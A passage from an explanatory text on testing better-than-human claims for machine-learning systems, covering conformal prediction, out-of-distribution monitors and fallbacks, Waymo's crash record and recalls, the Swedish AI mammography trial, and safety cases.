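These methods measure doubt about which label is right, not about whether the image is familiar, so a familiar photograph can score low if it shows several objects, and an unfamiliar one can score high. Li and colleagues tested monitors on 14 image classifiers, setting them to accept 95% of familiar images. On average, common score-based monitors also accepted more than 60% of unfamiliar images.

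Conformal prediction turns unreliable scores into a set of answers with a known chance of containing the right one. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (Angelopoulos and Bates, 2021) explains the usual procedure. Suppose a model labels road users as pedestrians, cyclists or others, and the carmaker accepts an error rate α of 10%.

1. The carmaker sets aside *n* labelled images that the model has never seen, say 500.
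2. For each image, it computes 1 minus the model's score for the right label. The result is high when the model is badly wrong.
3. It sorts the results from lowest to highest and picks number (*n* + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. Here that is number 451. Call its value *q*.
4. For each new image, the monitor keeps every label with a score of at least 1 − *q*.

If *q* is 0.7, the monitor keeps labels that score 0.3 or more. For an image with scores of 0.55 for pedestrian, 0.35 for cyclist and 0.10 for other, the set contains both pedestrian and cyclist, and the car can slow down because the answer is unclear.

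If the new image comes from the same source as the 500, the set contains the right label with a probability between 1 − α and 1 − α + 1/(*n* + 1), here between 90% and 90.2%. This is because the new image's result is equally likely to take any of the 501 places in the order, so the chance that it falls in the first 451 is 451/501, or just over 90%. The guarantee holds even for a poor model, although its sets will be large and unhelpful. A carmaker that wanted 99.9% would need at least 999 labelled images, because with fewer the method has to keep every label.

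*Conformal Object Detection by Sequential Risk Control* (Andéol, Mossina and colleagues, 2025) extends the guarantees to object detectors, which must both select boxes and locate each object. For the crossing, the result could be a box with a margin wide enough to contain the whole pedestrian in a stated share of cases. *Robust Vision-Based Runway Detection through Conformal Prediction and Conformal mAP* (2025) applies conformal prediction to runway detection.

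The guarantee depends on the new images coming from the same source as the labelled ones, so it fails in the situation where a monitor is most needed. In fog, for example, the new image's place in the order is no longer random. *Calibration, Uncertainty Communication, and Deployment Readiness in CKD Risk Prediction* (Eniolade, 2026) tested five models for kidney disease trained on patients from a hospital in India. The models produced sets that contained the right answer for 80 to 98% of other patients from the same data, but for only 21 to 25% of 97 patients in Boston, against a target of 90%. This was an extreme test, because the Boston records lacked 7 of the 24 measurements and Eniolade filled them in with typical Indian values, so the result doesn't establish how large the drop would usually be.

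The guarantee also holds only on average, and *Scaling Full Conformal Image Classifiers* (2026) warns that it need not hold for every subgroup. If a tenth of images are taken at dusk and the rest by day, coverage of 45% at dusk and 95% by day still averages 90%. Angelopoulos and Bates describe a version that calibrates each group separately, which requires enough labelled images from each.

One way to recover some of the coverage lost when conditions shift is to recalibrate with unlabelled images from the new conditions, using the model's own predictions as labels. In *Coverage Guarantees for Pseudo-Calibrated Conformal Prediction under Distribution Shift* (Siahkali, Verma and Gupta, 2026), this worked on standard image collections but made the prediction sets larger. The theory also requires a limit on the size of the shift, and a carmaker may not know that limit.

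### Plausibility checks on outputs

The last kind of monitor checks a model's outputs against facts about the world. Because people don't vanish, Hawkins and colleagues suggest that a car should ignore the brief disappearance of a pedestrian it has already detected. They also suggest taking the majority result from a series of images. This helps less when the same error affects many of the images, for example because a parked van hides a person in all of them.

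Another check compares a person's height in the image with their distance from the camera. With the camera described earlier, an adult 50 metres away is about 79 pixels tall. If the detector draws a box 200 pixels tall around someone whose feet appear to be 50 metres away, that person would have to be 4.3 metres tall, so either the box or the distance is wrong.

These checks are easy to run and explain, but they can't catch errors that look plausible. If the detector never finds a pedestrian, it produces no box whose size or movement the monitor could test.

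### Three monitors on a landing aircraft

Dario and colleagues compared three kinds of monitor on their runway detector. The first checked the aircraft's position and angle against the written limits. The second checked the four image properties. The third raised an alarm when any of the model's internal values fell outside the range recorded during correct detections in training.

They used the 2,212 test images mentioned earlier, which are computer-generated and show 79 runways that the model had not seen in training. The model was small, and they counted its answer as correct only if its box overlapped the true box by at least 70%. The table's first three columns of figures are shares of all images, and the last is calculated from them.

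| Monitor | Errors caught | Errors missed | Correct results rejected | Error rate in accepted images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 20.2% | 0% | 20.2% |
| Position and angle | 4.6% | 15.6% | 15.9% | 19.6% |
| Image properties | 4.1% | 16.1% | 15.0% | 19.9% |
| Internal values | 4.0% | 16.2% | 6.6% | 18.1% |
| All three | 9.7% | 10.5% | 31.1% | 17.7% |

Together the monitors caught nearly half of the errors, but they also rejected 41% of all images. Rejecting 41% at random would have caught about 41% of the errors, so the model was only slightly more reliable on the images that remained. Dario and colleagues stress that the monitors' separate gains almost add up. Real errors accounted for 38% of the alarms from the monitor of internal values, compared with 21 to 22% for the other two.

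The results changed on corrupted versions of these images. With the strongest random noise, the monitor of image properties rejected every image, while the monitor of internal values caught only about one error in 17. With medium frosted-glass blur, the model failed on 39% of images, and the monitor of image properties caught less than a sixth of these errors. In the thickest simulated fog, the monitor of image properties caught nearly all the errors, but it rejected 95% of the images, although the model was right on 71%.

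Dario and colleagues conclude that the monitors reject too many good results for use in safety-critical systems. A better detector and better monitors might perform much better, but the experiment shows why the number of errors a monitor catches is of little use without the number of correct results it rejects.

### Whether the monitored system still beats people

Some invented figures show how good a monitor has to be. Suppose that 2% of operation falls outside the stated conditions. The model errs in 0.1% of cases inside them and 10% outside, while people err in 0.2% of all cases. Without a monitor, the model's error rate is

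0.98 × 0.1% + 0.02 × 10% = 0.298%.

The model makes half as many errors as people in the conditions its maker tested, but it loses to them overall.

Now add a monitor that catches 90% of the outside cases and raises a false alarm in 1% of the inside ones. The model handles the cases without an alarm, and its errors there amount to

0.98 × 0.99 × 0.1% + 0.02 × 0.10 × 10% = 0.117%

of all cases. The fallback receives 0.02 × 0.90 + 0.98 × 0.01 = 2.78% of cases. For the whole system to beat people, errors by the fallback must add less than 0.2% − 0.117% = 0.083%. The fallback must therefore err in less than 0.083/2.78, or about 3%, of the cases it receives.

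The table shows what happens when one figure at a time changes. It assumes that people's overall error rate stays at 0.2%.

| Situation | Errors left by the model | Cases sent to the fallback | Fallback must err in less than |
|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 0.117% | 2.78% | 3.0% |
| Monitor catches only 50% | 0.197% | 1.98% | 0.15% |
| False alarms rise to 10% | 0.108% | 11.6% | 0.8% |
| 5% of operation is outside | 0.144% | 5.45% | 1.0% |

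If the monitor catches less than about 48% of the cases outside the conditions, the model's remaining errors alone exceed 0.2%, and the claim fails even if the fallback is perfect. False alarms affect the model's own error rate less, but they send many more cases to a fallback that may be worse than the model.

The calculation also assumes that the model errs equally often in the outside cases that the monitor catches and in those it misses. If the model errs in 30% of the missed cases, the fallback's limit falls from 3% to about 1.5%. This could easily happen, because an image that the monitor wrongly classes as normal may also cause the model to err.

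A "case" here has to be something like one approach to a crossing. If the 1% were the false alarm rate per image, a camera that takes 30 images a second would trigger a needless handover about every three seconds.

### Unfamiliar inputs and wrong answers

Many developers judge monitors by how well they recognise unfamiliar inputs, but the calculation requires the number of errors they prevent. In *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) assumed a perfect monitor that flags every unfamiliar image and no familiar ones, then counted the model errors it would catch in 54 combinations of images and networks. When the unfamiliar images showed kinds of objects that the network had never learned, the monitor missed more than 7% of errors in most combinations, because the network also made mistakes on familiar images. It missed more when the unfamiliar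 images were altered versions of familiar ones.

A monitor that rejects inputs outside the expected conditions can discard correct answers. Guérin and colleagues tested one network that was right on 93.7% of ordinary images and still right on 80.4% after they doubled the brightness. A monitor that rejected every brightened image would discard about four correct answers for each error it prevented.

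Guérin and colleagues therefore recommend judging monitors by the errors they catch. They also found that monitors work slightly better when engineers teach them what is normal using only the training images that the model gets right. For one monitor, this raised the share of errors caught from 75% to 77% without noticeably more false alarms.

Li and colleagues argue that models trained only to sort familiar classes are the wrong tool for recognising unfamiliar ones. Larger models do better, but performance improves slowly with size. The researchers gave a simple classifier the features of a very large model trained on internet-scale data, along with examples of both familiar and unfamiliar images, which a real monitor wouldn't have. On a difficult test, it still ranked more than 5% of pairs of familiar and unfamiliar images wrongly. Training a smaller model to be unsure about unusual images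 reduced its accuracy on altered versions of familiar images by more than 10%. A carmaker would do better to train the detector to work in ordinary rain than to train a monitor to flag it.

A monitor's test results also hold only for the shifts its testers chose. Li and colleagues trained a network to separate keyboards from porcupines and gave it a third class, "anything else", with cups and skyscrapers as examples. It correctly put bottles and cans in the third class but struggled with hamsters and mice. The 90% catch rate in the calculation therefore applies only to particular outside conditions, and it needs the same kind of evidence as the claim about the detector.

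### What theory rules out

Some of these failures would remain even with unlimited computing power. A monitor usually learns only from familiar examples, so when an input resembles none of them, the monitor can't distinguish a foreign input from a familiar kind missing from the examples. *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, 2024) proves that reliable detection is impossible in several settings and gives conditions under which it becomes possible.

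Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, show that detection can be impossible even if familiar and unfamiliar inputs never overlap, because countless boundaries fit any finite set of examples. If a known minimum distance separates the two groups, however, the monitor can accept any input within that distance of a recorded example and reject the rest. It never accepts an unfamiliar input, and its false alarms become rarer as examples accumulate. If the familiar inputs also occupy a region of limited size, engineers can calculate in advance how many examples they need.

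Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that existing monitors may do well on benchmarks because the data have helpful properties of this kind. A gap between normal images and those from a broken camera is plausible, but a gap between clear and foggy images is less plausible because fog thickens gradually.

*Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) proves that when a monitor reduces each input to a single number, some different collections of inputs will produce the same spread of numbers. If one of these collections is familiar and the other isn't, the monitor will flag the unfamiliar one no more often than the familiar one. For example, a monitor that measures only average brightness can't separate two sets of images that are equally bright. This is a reason to combine several measurements.

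*Self-Poisoning in Adaptive Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) examines monitors that adjust their own alarm threshold during use. If a growing share of images looks unusual, the cause could be a harmless change of season, in which case the threshold should rise, or a fault that the monitor should keep reporting. The paper constructs two such situations that produce identical unlabelled data, so no method using only those data can respond correctly to both.

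People can supply the missing information by labeling a sample of stored clips. Their labels are also needed to find out how serious a change is. In *Diagnosing Conformal Prediction Failures Under Distribution Shift* (2026), standard indicators detected a shift in all eight prediction tasks, but their readings barely correlated with how far the coverage of conformal prediction fell.

### Handing over in time

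An alarm prevents harm only if the fallback works. Hawkins and colleagues mention backup components and a safe but reduced mode of operation as possible responses. They also want developers to consider the limits of human oversight, including automation bias (the tendency to trust a machine's output too readily).

Time is the main limit on a human fallback when a car is 50 metres from a crossing. At 60 km/h, the car arrives in three seconds. In *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles* (2017), Eriksson and Stanton asked 26 people in a driving simulator to take back control when nothing was urgent. The drivers took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds, and at 60 km/h the slowest would have travelled more than 400 metres. People respond faster when the situation is urgent, but in *"Take over!"* (2013), Gold and colleagues found that drivers with five seconds' warning generally drove worse than those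 with seven, even though they decided sooner.

A handover can still work at dusk, because the light fades over many minutes. The car could warn the driver at 4,000 lux and require a response well before the light reaches the limit of 2,000. It can't give such notice of an underpass that isn't on its map or a splash of mud on the lens. In those cases the car has to act by itself, for example by braking. At the braking rate assumed earlier, it needs about 25 metres to stop from 60 km/h, so an alarm 50 metres from the crossing leaves 1.5 seconds for the monitor and the brakes to react.

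Stopping has its own risks, such as a collision from behind. If a car passes 30 crossings a day and the monitor raises false alarms at 1% of them, the car will brake needlessly about twice a week. Owners may start to ignore the system or switch it off.

A hospital has an easier task, because a doctor can usually read a rejected scan an hour later without harm. But the scans that a monitor rejects are likely to be harder than average, so the doctor's usual error rate may underestimate how often the doctor misreads them.

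The carmaker therefore has to measure the fallback's errors on the cases that trigger alarms. By the rule of three, about 100 independent trials without a failure would show with 95% confidence that the fallback errs in less than 3% of these cases. If the monitor caught only half of the outside cases, the fallback's error rate would have to be below 0.15%, and the carmaker would need about 2,000 trials to show that. If the fallback is a human driver, the trials should include people who have been travelling for an hour without touching the wheel, because volunteers waiting for an alarm will respond faster than drivers who aren't expecting one.

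## Two claims checked in use: driverless cars and breast screening

Waymo's robotaxis and a Swedish breast-screening trial have both produced better-than-human results in real use. Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, runs driverless taxis in 15 American cities, according to *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026). In Sweden, researchers randomly assigned about 106,000 women to have their mammograms read with or without AI assistance. Both results fit the five-part form of a better-than-human claim.

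| | Robotaxis | Breast screening |
|---|---|---|
| System | Waymo's cars, with remote staff who can advise them | One AI program with one or two radiologists |
| People | All drivers in the same areas | Two radiologists without AI |
| Comparison | Company crash reports against police records | Two groups of women, assigned by chance |
| Measure | Crashes per million miles | Cancers found at screening, and cancers found later |
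| Conditions | Streets other than freeways, in a few cities with little snow | Four sites in Sweden, with one type of X-ray machine |

Both systems include people, so neither result shows how well a model would do alone.

### Matching robotaxis with drivers

Robotaxi operators have to report even minor crashes to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), and ordinary drivers don't, so a simple count of crashes makes robotaxis look worse than they are. But Waymo's cars don't drive everywhere that people do, which could make them look better than they are.

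Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues (2025), in *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks*, matched human crashes to Waymo's by vehicle type, road type and location. Waymo uses this method on its public safety page. It counts police-reported crashes of passenger vehicles in the counties where it operates, excluding those on freeways, and divides by the miles people drove on the same roads. It then adjusts for where in each city its cars drive, because busy districts have more crashes per mile. If the cars do a third of their driving downtown, the downtown crash rate should get a third of the weight in the human benchmark.

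The next adjustment is for unreported crashes. NHTSA estimates that 32% of injury crashes don't reach the police, so the true number is 1/0.68, or about 1.47, times the reported one. Waymo makes this correction for injury crashes in general but not for serious injuries or crashes that set off an airbag, and omitting it there probably favours the human drivers.

Analysts must also count the same thing for robotaxis and human drivers. If two cars each drive 100 miles and then hit each other, there has been one crash in 200 miles, but one crashed vehicle for every 100 miles driven. A robotaxi company counts its own cars' crashes, so the human figure has to count crashed vehicles too. In the United States in 2022, there were 1.9 crashes and 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles. Comparing robotaxis with the first figure would make human drivers look much safer than they are.

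### 271.3 million miles

By June 2026 Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. Waymo calculates that they had 82% fewer injury crashes and 82% fewer crashes in which an airbag went off than human drivers would have had over the same distance. Without Waymo's correction for unreported crashes, the reduction in injury crashes would be about 74%.

For crashes with a serious injury or a death, the reduction is 95%. The published figures imply three such crashes, where human drivers would have had 58. Even with so few crashes, the 95% confidence interval runs from an 85% to a 99% reduction, if the 58 is right. Waymo gives no separate result for deaths because it has driven too few miles. Even with no deaths, 271.3 million miles would fall just short of the 275 million that Kalra and Paddock calculated.

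The advantage varies by type of crash. Waymo's cars had 15 injury crashes at intersections against an expected 404, and 88 rear-end injury crashes against an expected 169. They injured pedestrians in 7 crashes against an expected 93. The pedestrian figure is the closest to the pedestrian detector's task, but it measures the performance of the whole car, not just the detector.

The totals also combine every version of the software since driverless service began. Waymo points out that most of the miles are recent because the fleet has grown so fast, and that splitting the record by version would leave too few crashes for each one. Both points are fair, but the combined record still can't show how safe the latest version is.

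### An independent count

The most useful check is a study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group funded by American insurers. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) studied crashes from July 2021 to December 2024. They began with 1,692 reports from all robotaxi companies and merged duplicates, which left 977 incidents. They then removed cases that were off public roads, involved no real crash, or happened while a person was driving. They had to decide which of the remaining 736 were comparable with the crashes in police records.

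For each incident, the researchers asked whether a reasonable person would have called the police if the car had carried no expensive sensors and no company name. If no two of the three researchers agreed, all three discussed the case. They answered "yes" or "maybe" for 159 incidents, 64 of which involved driverless Waymo cars.

Those cars had 64 crashes in about 50 million miles, or 1.28 per million. The human rate in the same areas was 4.06, so Waymo's was 68% lower. The human rate is based on about 900,000 crashes, so nearly all the statistical uncertainty comes from Waymo's 64. The standard error of a count of independent events is roughly its square root, here 8, and two standard errors either side of 64 gives an interval of about 48 to 80 crashes. An exact method gives 49 to 82. At the human rate, the cars would have had 203 crashes, so Waymo's crash rate was between 60% and 76% lower.

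The same calculation for each city gives much wider intervals.

| City | Driverless miles (millions) | Waymo's crashes | Crashes at the human rate | Difference | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 28.2 | 31 | 131 | −76% | −84% to −66% |
| San Francisco | 16.0 | 25 | 38 | −35% | −58% to −4% |
| Los Angeles | 5.2 | 6 | 21 | −71% | −89% to −37% |
| Austin | 0.6 | 2 | 1.9 | +4% | −87% to +274% |
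| All four | 50.0 | 64 | 203 | −68% | −76% to −60% |

The four expected numbers add up to 192, not 203, because the overall human rate reflects where people drive rather than where Waymo does. Los Angeles accounts for 41% of the human miles but 10% of Waymo's. Using 192 lowers the overall reduction only slightly, from 68% to 67%.

The Austin result is compatible with Waymo crashing an eighth as often as people or nearly four times as often. With one crash fewer, its rate would have been 48% below the human rate, and with one more, 55% above it. Even a perfect record would have proved little. By the rule of three, no crashes in 555,000 miles would leave an upper bound of 5.4 per million, and the human rate in Austin was 3.5. (Teoh and colleagues' text gives Waymo's rate as 3% higher, where IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) has 4%. The difference is a matter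 of rounding.)

Waymo has since driven 21 million miles in Austin and reports 84% fewer injury crashes there than the human benchmark. Austin was therefore probably not an exception, although this later result comes from the company and covers injury crashes rather than all reportable crashes. Waymo also lists a 100% reduction in serious-injury crashes in Atlanta, but that figure could mislead because human drivers would have had only about two such crashes over the same 8.6 million miles.

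### Which crashes count

The researchers' judgement about which incidents to count affects the result more than chance does. Waymo's driverless cars had 372 incidents in the IIHS sample. Teoh and colleagues classed 25 as reportable, 39 as possibly reportable and 308 as too minor. Waymo's rate would have been 88% below the human rate if they had counted only the 25, and 83% above it if they had counted all 372.

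Neither extreme would be a fair comparison, but the range shows how much depends on interpreting short, often partly redacted descriptions. As a check, Teoh and colleagues looked at police involvement across all companies and found it in 68% of the "yes" cases, 42% of the "maybe" cases and 16% of the "too minor" cases. They suggest from this that they may have counted too many crashes. But the "too minor" group is large enough for its 16% to matter. Applied to Waymo's 372 incidents, the three percentages give about 83 with police involvement, more than the 64 Teoh and colleagues counted.

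If the count were 83, Waymo's rate would still be 59% below the human rate. Police may also attend robotaxi incidents that they would ignore if the car were private. Waymo would match the human rate only if a reasonable person would report 45% of the incidents that the researchers dismissed, which seems very unlikely.

Unlike Waymo's own analysis, the IIHS study also does not correct for injury crashes that people fail to report, which makes its comparison less favorable to Waymo.

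San Francisco shows how much the human baseline can vary. Among the three cities with a useful sample in the IIHS study, it has the smallest reduction in crashes, yet on Waymo's page it has the largest reduction in injury crashes, 90%. Part of the gap arises because the two sources count different crashes. For injury crashes alone, the IIHS data give a reduction of about 76%, although that rests on only five Waymo crashes. The human crash rates differ far more than the reductions do. Waymo's benchmark is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, while the IIHS figure is 1.27. Removing the correction for unreported crashes lowers Waymo's benchmark to about 4.6, which is still more than three times the IIHS figure.

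The most likely reason is geography. Teoh and colleagues used the whole urban area, which includes Oakland and other places across the bay, while Waymo's cars stayed roughly within San Francisco County. The county's crowded streets are probably more dangerous per mile, so the IIHS baseline would understate how often people crash there. Minor crashes may also be missing from the police records, since injury crashes make up 53% of the human total in San Francisco but 29% in Phoenix. A difference this large still deserves a closer look from outside the company, and Waymo publishes the data needed for one. If the IIHS baseline needed only the correction for unreported crashes, Waymo's current injury rate would be about 64% lower than people's, instead of 90%.

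### Empty cars, drunk drivers and other companies

Empty seats can't explain most of the drop in injury crashes, because crashes that set off an airbag fell by as much, and Waymo says airbags go off whether or not a car has passengers. Waymo also says it counts injuries to anyone in the crash. Still, some critics object that a robotaxi often has nobody inside to be hurt, and Teoh and colleagues agree that this lowers the injury rate. In the IIHS study, 31 of the 64 cars were empty.

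The human baseline also includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones. That makes it the right baseline for a city that wants to know what happens if robotaxis replace ordinary driving, but beating it doesn't show that Waymo's cars drive better than a careful, sober person. Teoh and colleagues add that a crash rate below the human average does not by itself make a system "safe". Waymo has run simulations comparing its system with a model of an attentive, unimpaired driver, but nobody records how many miles such people drive, so their real crash rate is unknown.

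Older cars are a similar problem because they lack newer safety features, but there is some evidence that this accounts for little of the gap. Waymo describes a study with the reinsurer Swiss Re, covering 25 million miles, which found that Waymo's cars had 92% fewer injury claims than human-driven cars overall and 90% fewer than recent human-driven models.

None of this evidence extends to other companies. Cruise, a robotaxi company owned by General Motors, had 41 comparable driverless crashes in the IIHS sample before it took its cars off the road in October 2023. That is fewer than Waymo's 64, but Cruise's mileage was not available, so its crash rate is unknown. Companies must report crashes but may keep their mileage private. Teoh and colleagues, who had to rely on Waymo's own mileage figures, want regulators to require companies to report their monthly mileage for each location, with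 separate figures for driverless and supervised driving.

Within Waymo's cities, the data don't allow a comparison with human drivers for each condition. Of the 64 Waymo crashes, 41% happened in the dark, compared with 27% of human crashes. The cars may be worse at night, or robotaxis may do more of their driving then, and it's impossible to tell which without knowing how many miles were driven in the dark. Only two of the Waymo crashes happened on wet roads, too few to support a claim about rain.

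### Floodwater and closed lanes

Two recalls of Waymo's cars in 2026 concerned conditions that the crash rates hardly reflect. A recall is a formal notice of a safety defect. Because Waymo owns its cars, it can respond by changing their software or where they may drive.

The first began on 20 April, when an empty Waymo car came to a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph limit. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the car detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed, but drove on. In the terms used for monitors, the detection worked but the fallback failed. The recall covered 3,791 vehicles.

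The second concerned freeway construction zones. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) lists one event in Phoenix on 11 April and five on 19 April, in which cars drove past ramp closure signs. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes where construction was under way. Waymo found that the software had failed to recognise the construction zone, had given too much priority to avoiding other hazards, or both.

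These events could scarcely have affected the averages. Waymo's benchmark comparison leaves out freeways because the company has driven too few miles on them. The flooded road was an ordinary street, but one event among hundreds of millions of miles barely changes the average, and crash rates exclude cars that enter floodwater or a closed lane without hitting anything.

It is harder to say whether the cars are worse than people in these conditions, because human drivers also enter floodwater and closed lanes, and the recall reports give no human rate for comparison. But seven cars making the same mistake in one day is different from seven drivers doing so, because cars that run the same software share its faults. A single closure with confusing cones can cause the same mistake in every car that passes. Shared faults also make the 64 crashes less independent than their interval assumes, though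 probably not by much, since the crashes were spread over several cities and years.

### Narrowing the conditions while preparing a fix

Within a day of the flood, Waymo narrowed what it calls the approved scope of operation, in effect the operational design domain (ODD). It used weather-related controls and map changes to exclude more times and places with a raised risk of flooding on faster roads. Every affected car had the restriction by 20 April, 16 days before Waymo filed the recall. NHTSA noted in a letter of 11 May that Waymo still had to describe its final remedy.

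This kind of restriction has a practical advantage over new software because a car that stays away from roads likely to flood doesn't have to judge the depth of the water. The restriction depends instead on forecasts and maps, which are easier to check but can miss flooding from a burst water main on a dry day. It also leaves passengers without a service in the excluded places. And it narrows the claim, because Waymo's results in heavy rain after 20 April come from a system that avoids some of the worst roads.

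Waymo first restricted freeway driving in April, lifted the restriction after operational changes, and imposed it again on 19 May after the Bay Area events. NHTSA's record described the software remedy only in outline when Waymo first filed the recall on 17 June, but the July update gives more detail. The new software is better at recognising construction zones, gives them more weight against other hazards, and slows the car when it may have entered one. Freeway driving resumed on 25 June.

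*Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that eight Waymo cars entered closed freeway lanes between 1 October and 6 November. Waymo updated its software on 6 November to reduce the cars' exposure to such lanes, according to *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026). Despite the update, three more cars drove into lanes closed off with cones three days later. None of the 11 events caused a collision.

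California's Department of Motor Vehicles then barred Waymo from the state's freeways starting 11 November. It called the driverless freeway operations an "imminent hazard to public safety", according to KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*. The department will lift the restriction only when Waymo shows that it has corrected the problem. Waymo also stopped freeway trips in its other markets. On 19 November it filed a new recall for 4,488 vehicles, and at the end of the month it was still working on a permanent remedy.

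Nobody was hurt, and the cars' overall injury rate is far below the human one, but the people at risk in a closed lane are construction workers on foot, who gain little from safer intersections elsewhere. The regulator's decision fits the evidence, since it let the cars keep driving on the streets where they have a long record and took them off the others. Waymo will need results from many different lane closures before freeway trips resume, because the June software had presumably passed Waymo's own tests.

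### Mammograms read with AI

Swedish screening programmes normally have two radiologists read each mammogram. The Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence (MASAI) trial tested AI-supported screening as an alternative at four sites in southwest Sweden. Gommers and colleagues (2026) published its main results in the Lancet as *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening...*.

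Women aged 40 to 80 who came for screening took part unless they opted out. After the images were taken, a computer randomly assigned each examination to one of two groups. In the control group, two radiologists read each mammogram without AI. In the other group, a program called Transpara first gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read examinations scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. The radiologists could see the score, and for scores of 8 or more the program also marked suspicious areas.

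The trial therefore compared radiologists using AI with two radiologists working without it, and a person looked at every mammogram. A headline saying that AI beat radiologists would be wrong, and a hospital that let the program clear low-risk mammograms by itself could not cite this trial in support.

The researchers then followed the women for two years to count interval cancers, which are diagnosed between a clear screening result and the next screening.

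| | Radiologists using AI | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Share of cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of women without cancer correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Radiologists using AI found a share of the cancers that was 6.7 percentage points larger, without raising more false alarms. The interval for that difference runs from about 0.7 to 12.6 points, so chance is an unlikely explanation, but the size of the gain is uncertain.

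Interval cancers were 12% less common in the AI group, but the confidence interval runs from 35% fewer to 18% more, so the fall is not statistically significant. The trial aimed to show that AI-supported reading is not much worse, allowing for up to 20% more interval cancers, and the upper limit of 18% is just within that margin. An interim analysis had found that radiologists made 44% fewer readings in the AI group, so a health service that is short of radiologists could reasonably adopt the system even if its results were only equal. A trial would need about 570,000 women in each group to have the usual 80% chance of detecting a true 12% fall.

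Radiologists using AI found 76 more cancers at screening than those in the control group, but only 11 fewer appeared afterwards as interval cancers. If the AI group had had as many interval cancers as the control group, its share of cancers found at screening would still have been 78.4%. So about two-thirds of the improvement in that share comes from finding more cancers at screening, whether or not they would have caused symptoms within two years.

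Some of the extra cancers would probably have been found at a later screening, at a more advanced stage, so finding them early is a benefit. Others may have been growing too slowly to ever harm the woman, in which case she was treated unnecessarily. An earlier analysis by Hernström and colleagues (2025) found that 53 of the 76 were invasive and 23 had not spread beyond the place where they started. That is encouraging, but it doesn't show how many lives the system saves. The next rounds of screening should help, because they should find fewer cancers if AI has already caught some early.

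The human baseline is demanding, since the radiologists were moderately to highly experienced and worked in pairs. In the United States, a single radiologist usually reads each mammogram. AI might improve detection more there, but most of the saving in work would disappear, because the Swedish saving came from dropping the second reader.

The trial's conditions are also narrow. It used one version of one program and one type of mammography machine, in one country. It included no women under 40 and didn't record the women's ethnicity. A clinic with other machines would need its own tests before using the program.

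### Trials and records

The Swedish researchers avoid most of the arguments about Waymo because they assigned women to the two groups at random. A computer made the assignments, so the groups should be alike in age, breast density, family history and anything nobody recorded. The same clinics counted cancers in both groups in the same way. The researchers didn't have to estimate unreported cases or choose a comparison area, as one must when comparing Waymo with human drivers in San Francisco. The small difference in interval cancers could still be due to chance, but it is unlikely to come from a badly chosen baseline.

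Waymo's long record covers several cities, several years and whatever happened on the road, including floods and badly marked closures that the designers of a trial might have left out. A trial is also usually too small to reveal rare failures. If the screening program had a fault that affected one woman in 100,000, there would be a 59% chance that it affected none of the 53,043 women in the AI group. Hospitals that adopt the program therefore need to keep counting its failures.

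*Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann et al., 2025) is an observational study of 463,094 women at 12 German sites, where radiologists could choose whether to use a different AI program from the one in the Swedish trial. Those who used it found 17.6% more cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 29% more in the Swedish trial. Because the radiologists chose when to use AI, the examinations they read with it may have differed from the rest, and the researchers could adjust only for differences they had measured. The German study is therefore weaker evidence than the Swedish trial that AI caused the improvement, but it makes it less likely that the Swedish result depends on one program or four clinics.

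Robotaxis could have a randomised trial too. A ride-hailing company could assign each request at random to a robotaxi or a human driver, and fit the human-driven cars with the same recorders so that it captures every crash in both groups. If the true rates of injury crashes were those on Waymo's page, 0.67 per million miles for its cars and 3.77 for human drivers, about 3.6 million miles in each group would be enough to show a difference. Waymo drives that far in a couple of weeks at most. The trial would compare robotaxis with professional drivers instead of the general public, which is a different claim but may suit a city deciding whether to license robotaxis in place of taxis. It would still be far too short to show how the cars behave at an unusual lane closure.

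## The written argument and the decision to rely on the system

By now the carmaker has a list of operating conditions, test results for its pedestrian detector, a human baseline, and records of how its monitors and fallback perform. It still has to explain why all this justifies putting the detector in a car. Safety engineers do this in a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a given use in a given environment.

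In *Safety Cases*, Habli, Alexander and Hawkins (2020) trace the practice to the nuclear industry of the 1950s. Graydon and Holloway (2016), in *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*, explain why Britain extended it to other industries. In the 1970s a government committee observed that rules prescribing particular precautions encouraged firms to comply without thinking and were often out of date soon after they took effect. A safety case requires the operator to work out its own risks and justify its own precautions. A draft United Nations regulation on automated driving would also require a safety case and could take effect in early 2027, according to the British government's consultation *Automated vehicles* (2026).

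A claim in a safety case is a statement that can be true or false, such as "the detector misses no more than 7% of pedestrians within 50 metres". The context specifies what the claim covers, including the version of the detector, the car and the conditions. An assumption is something the engineers accept without arguing for it, for example that the brakes work. Evidence is a record that supports a claim, such as a test report. Each step of the argument also needs a reason why the evidence supports the claim. Bloomfield and colleagues write this reason as a "side claim", so that reviewers can challenge it. For a test report, the side claim might be that the test clips resemble what the car's camera will record at British crossings.

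### The six stages of AMLAS

AMLAS, a method from Hawkins and colleagues, develops the argument alongside the model, and each of its six stages produces one part of the safety case. Paterson and colleagues report that it has been used in healthcare, cars and aerospace.

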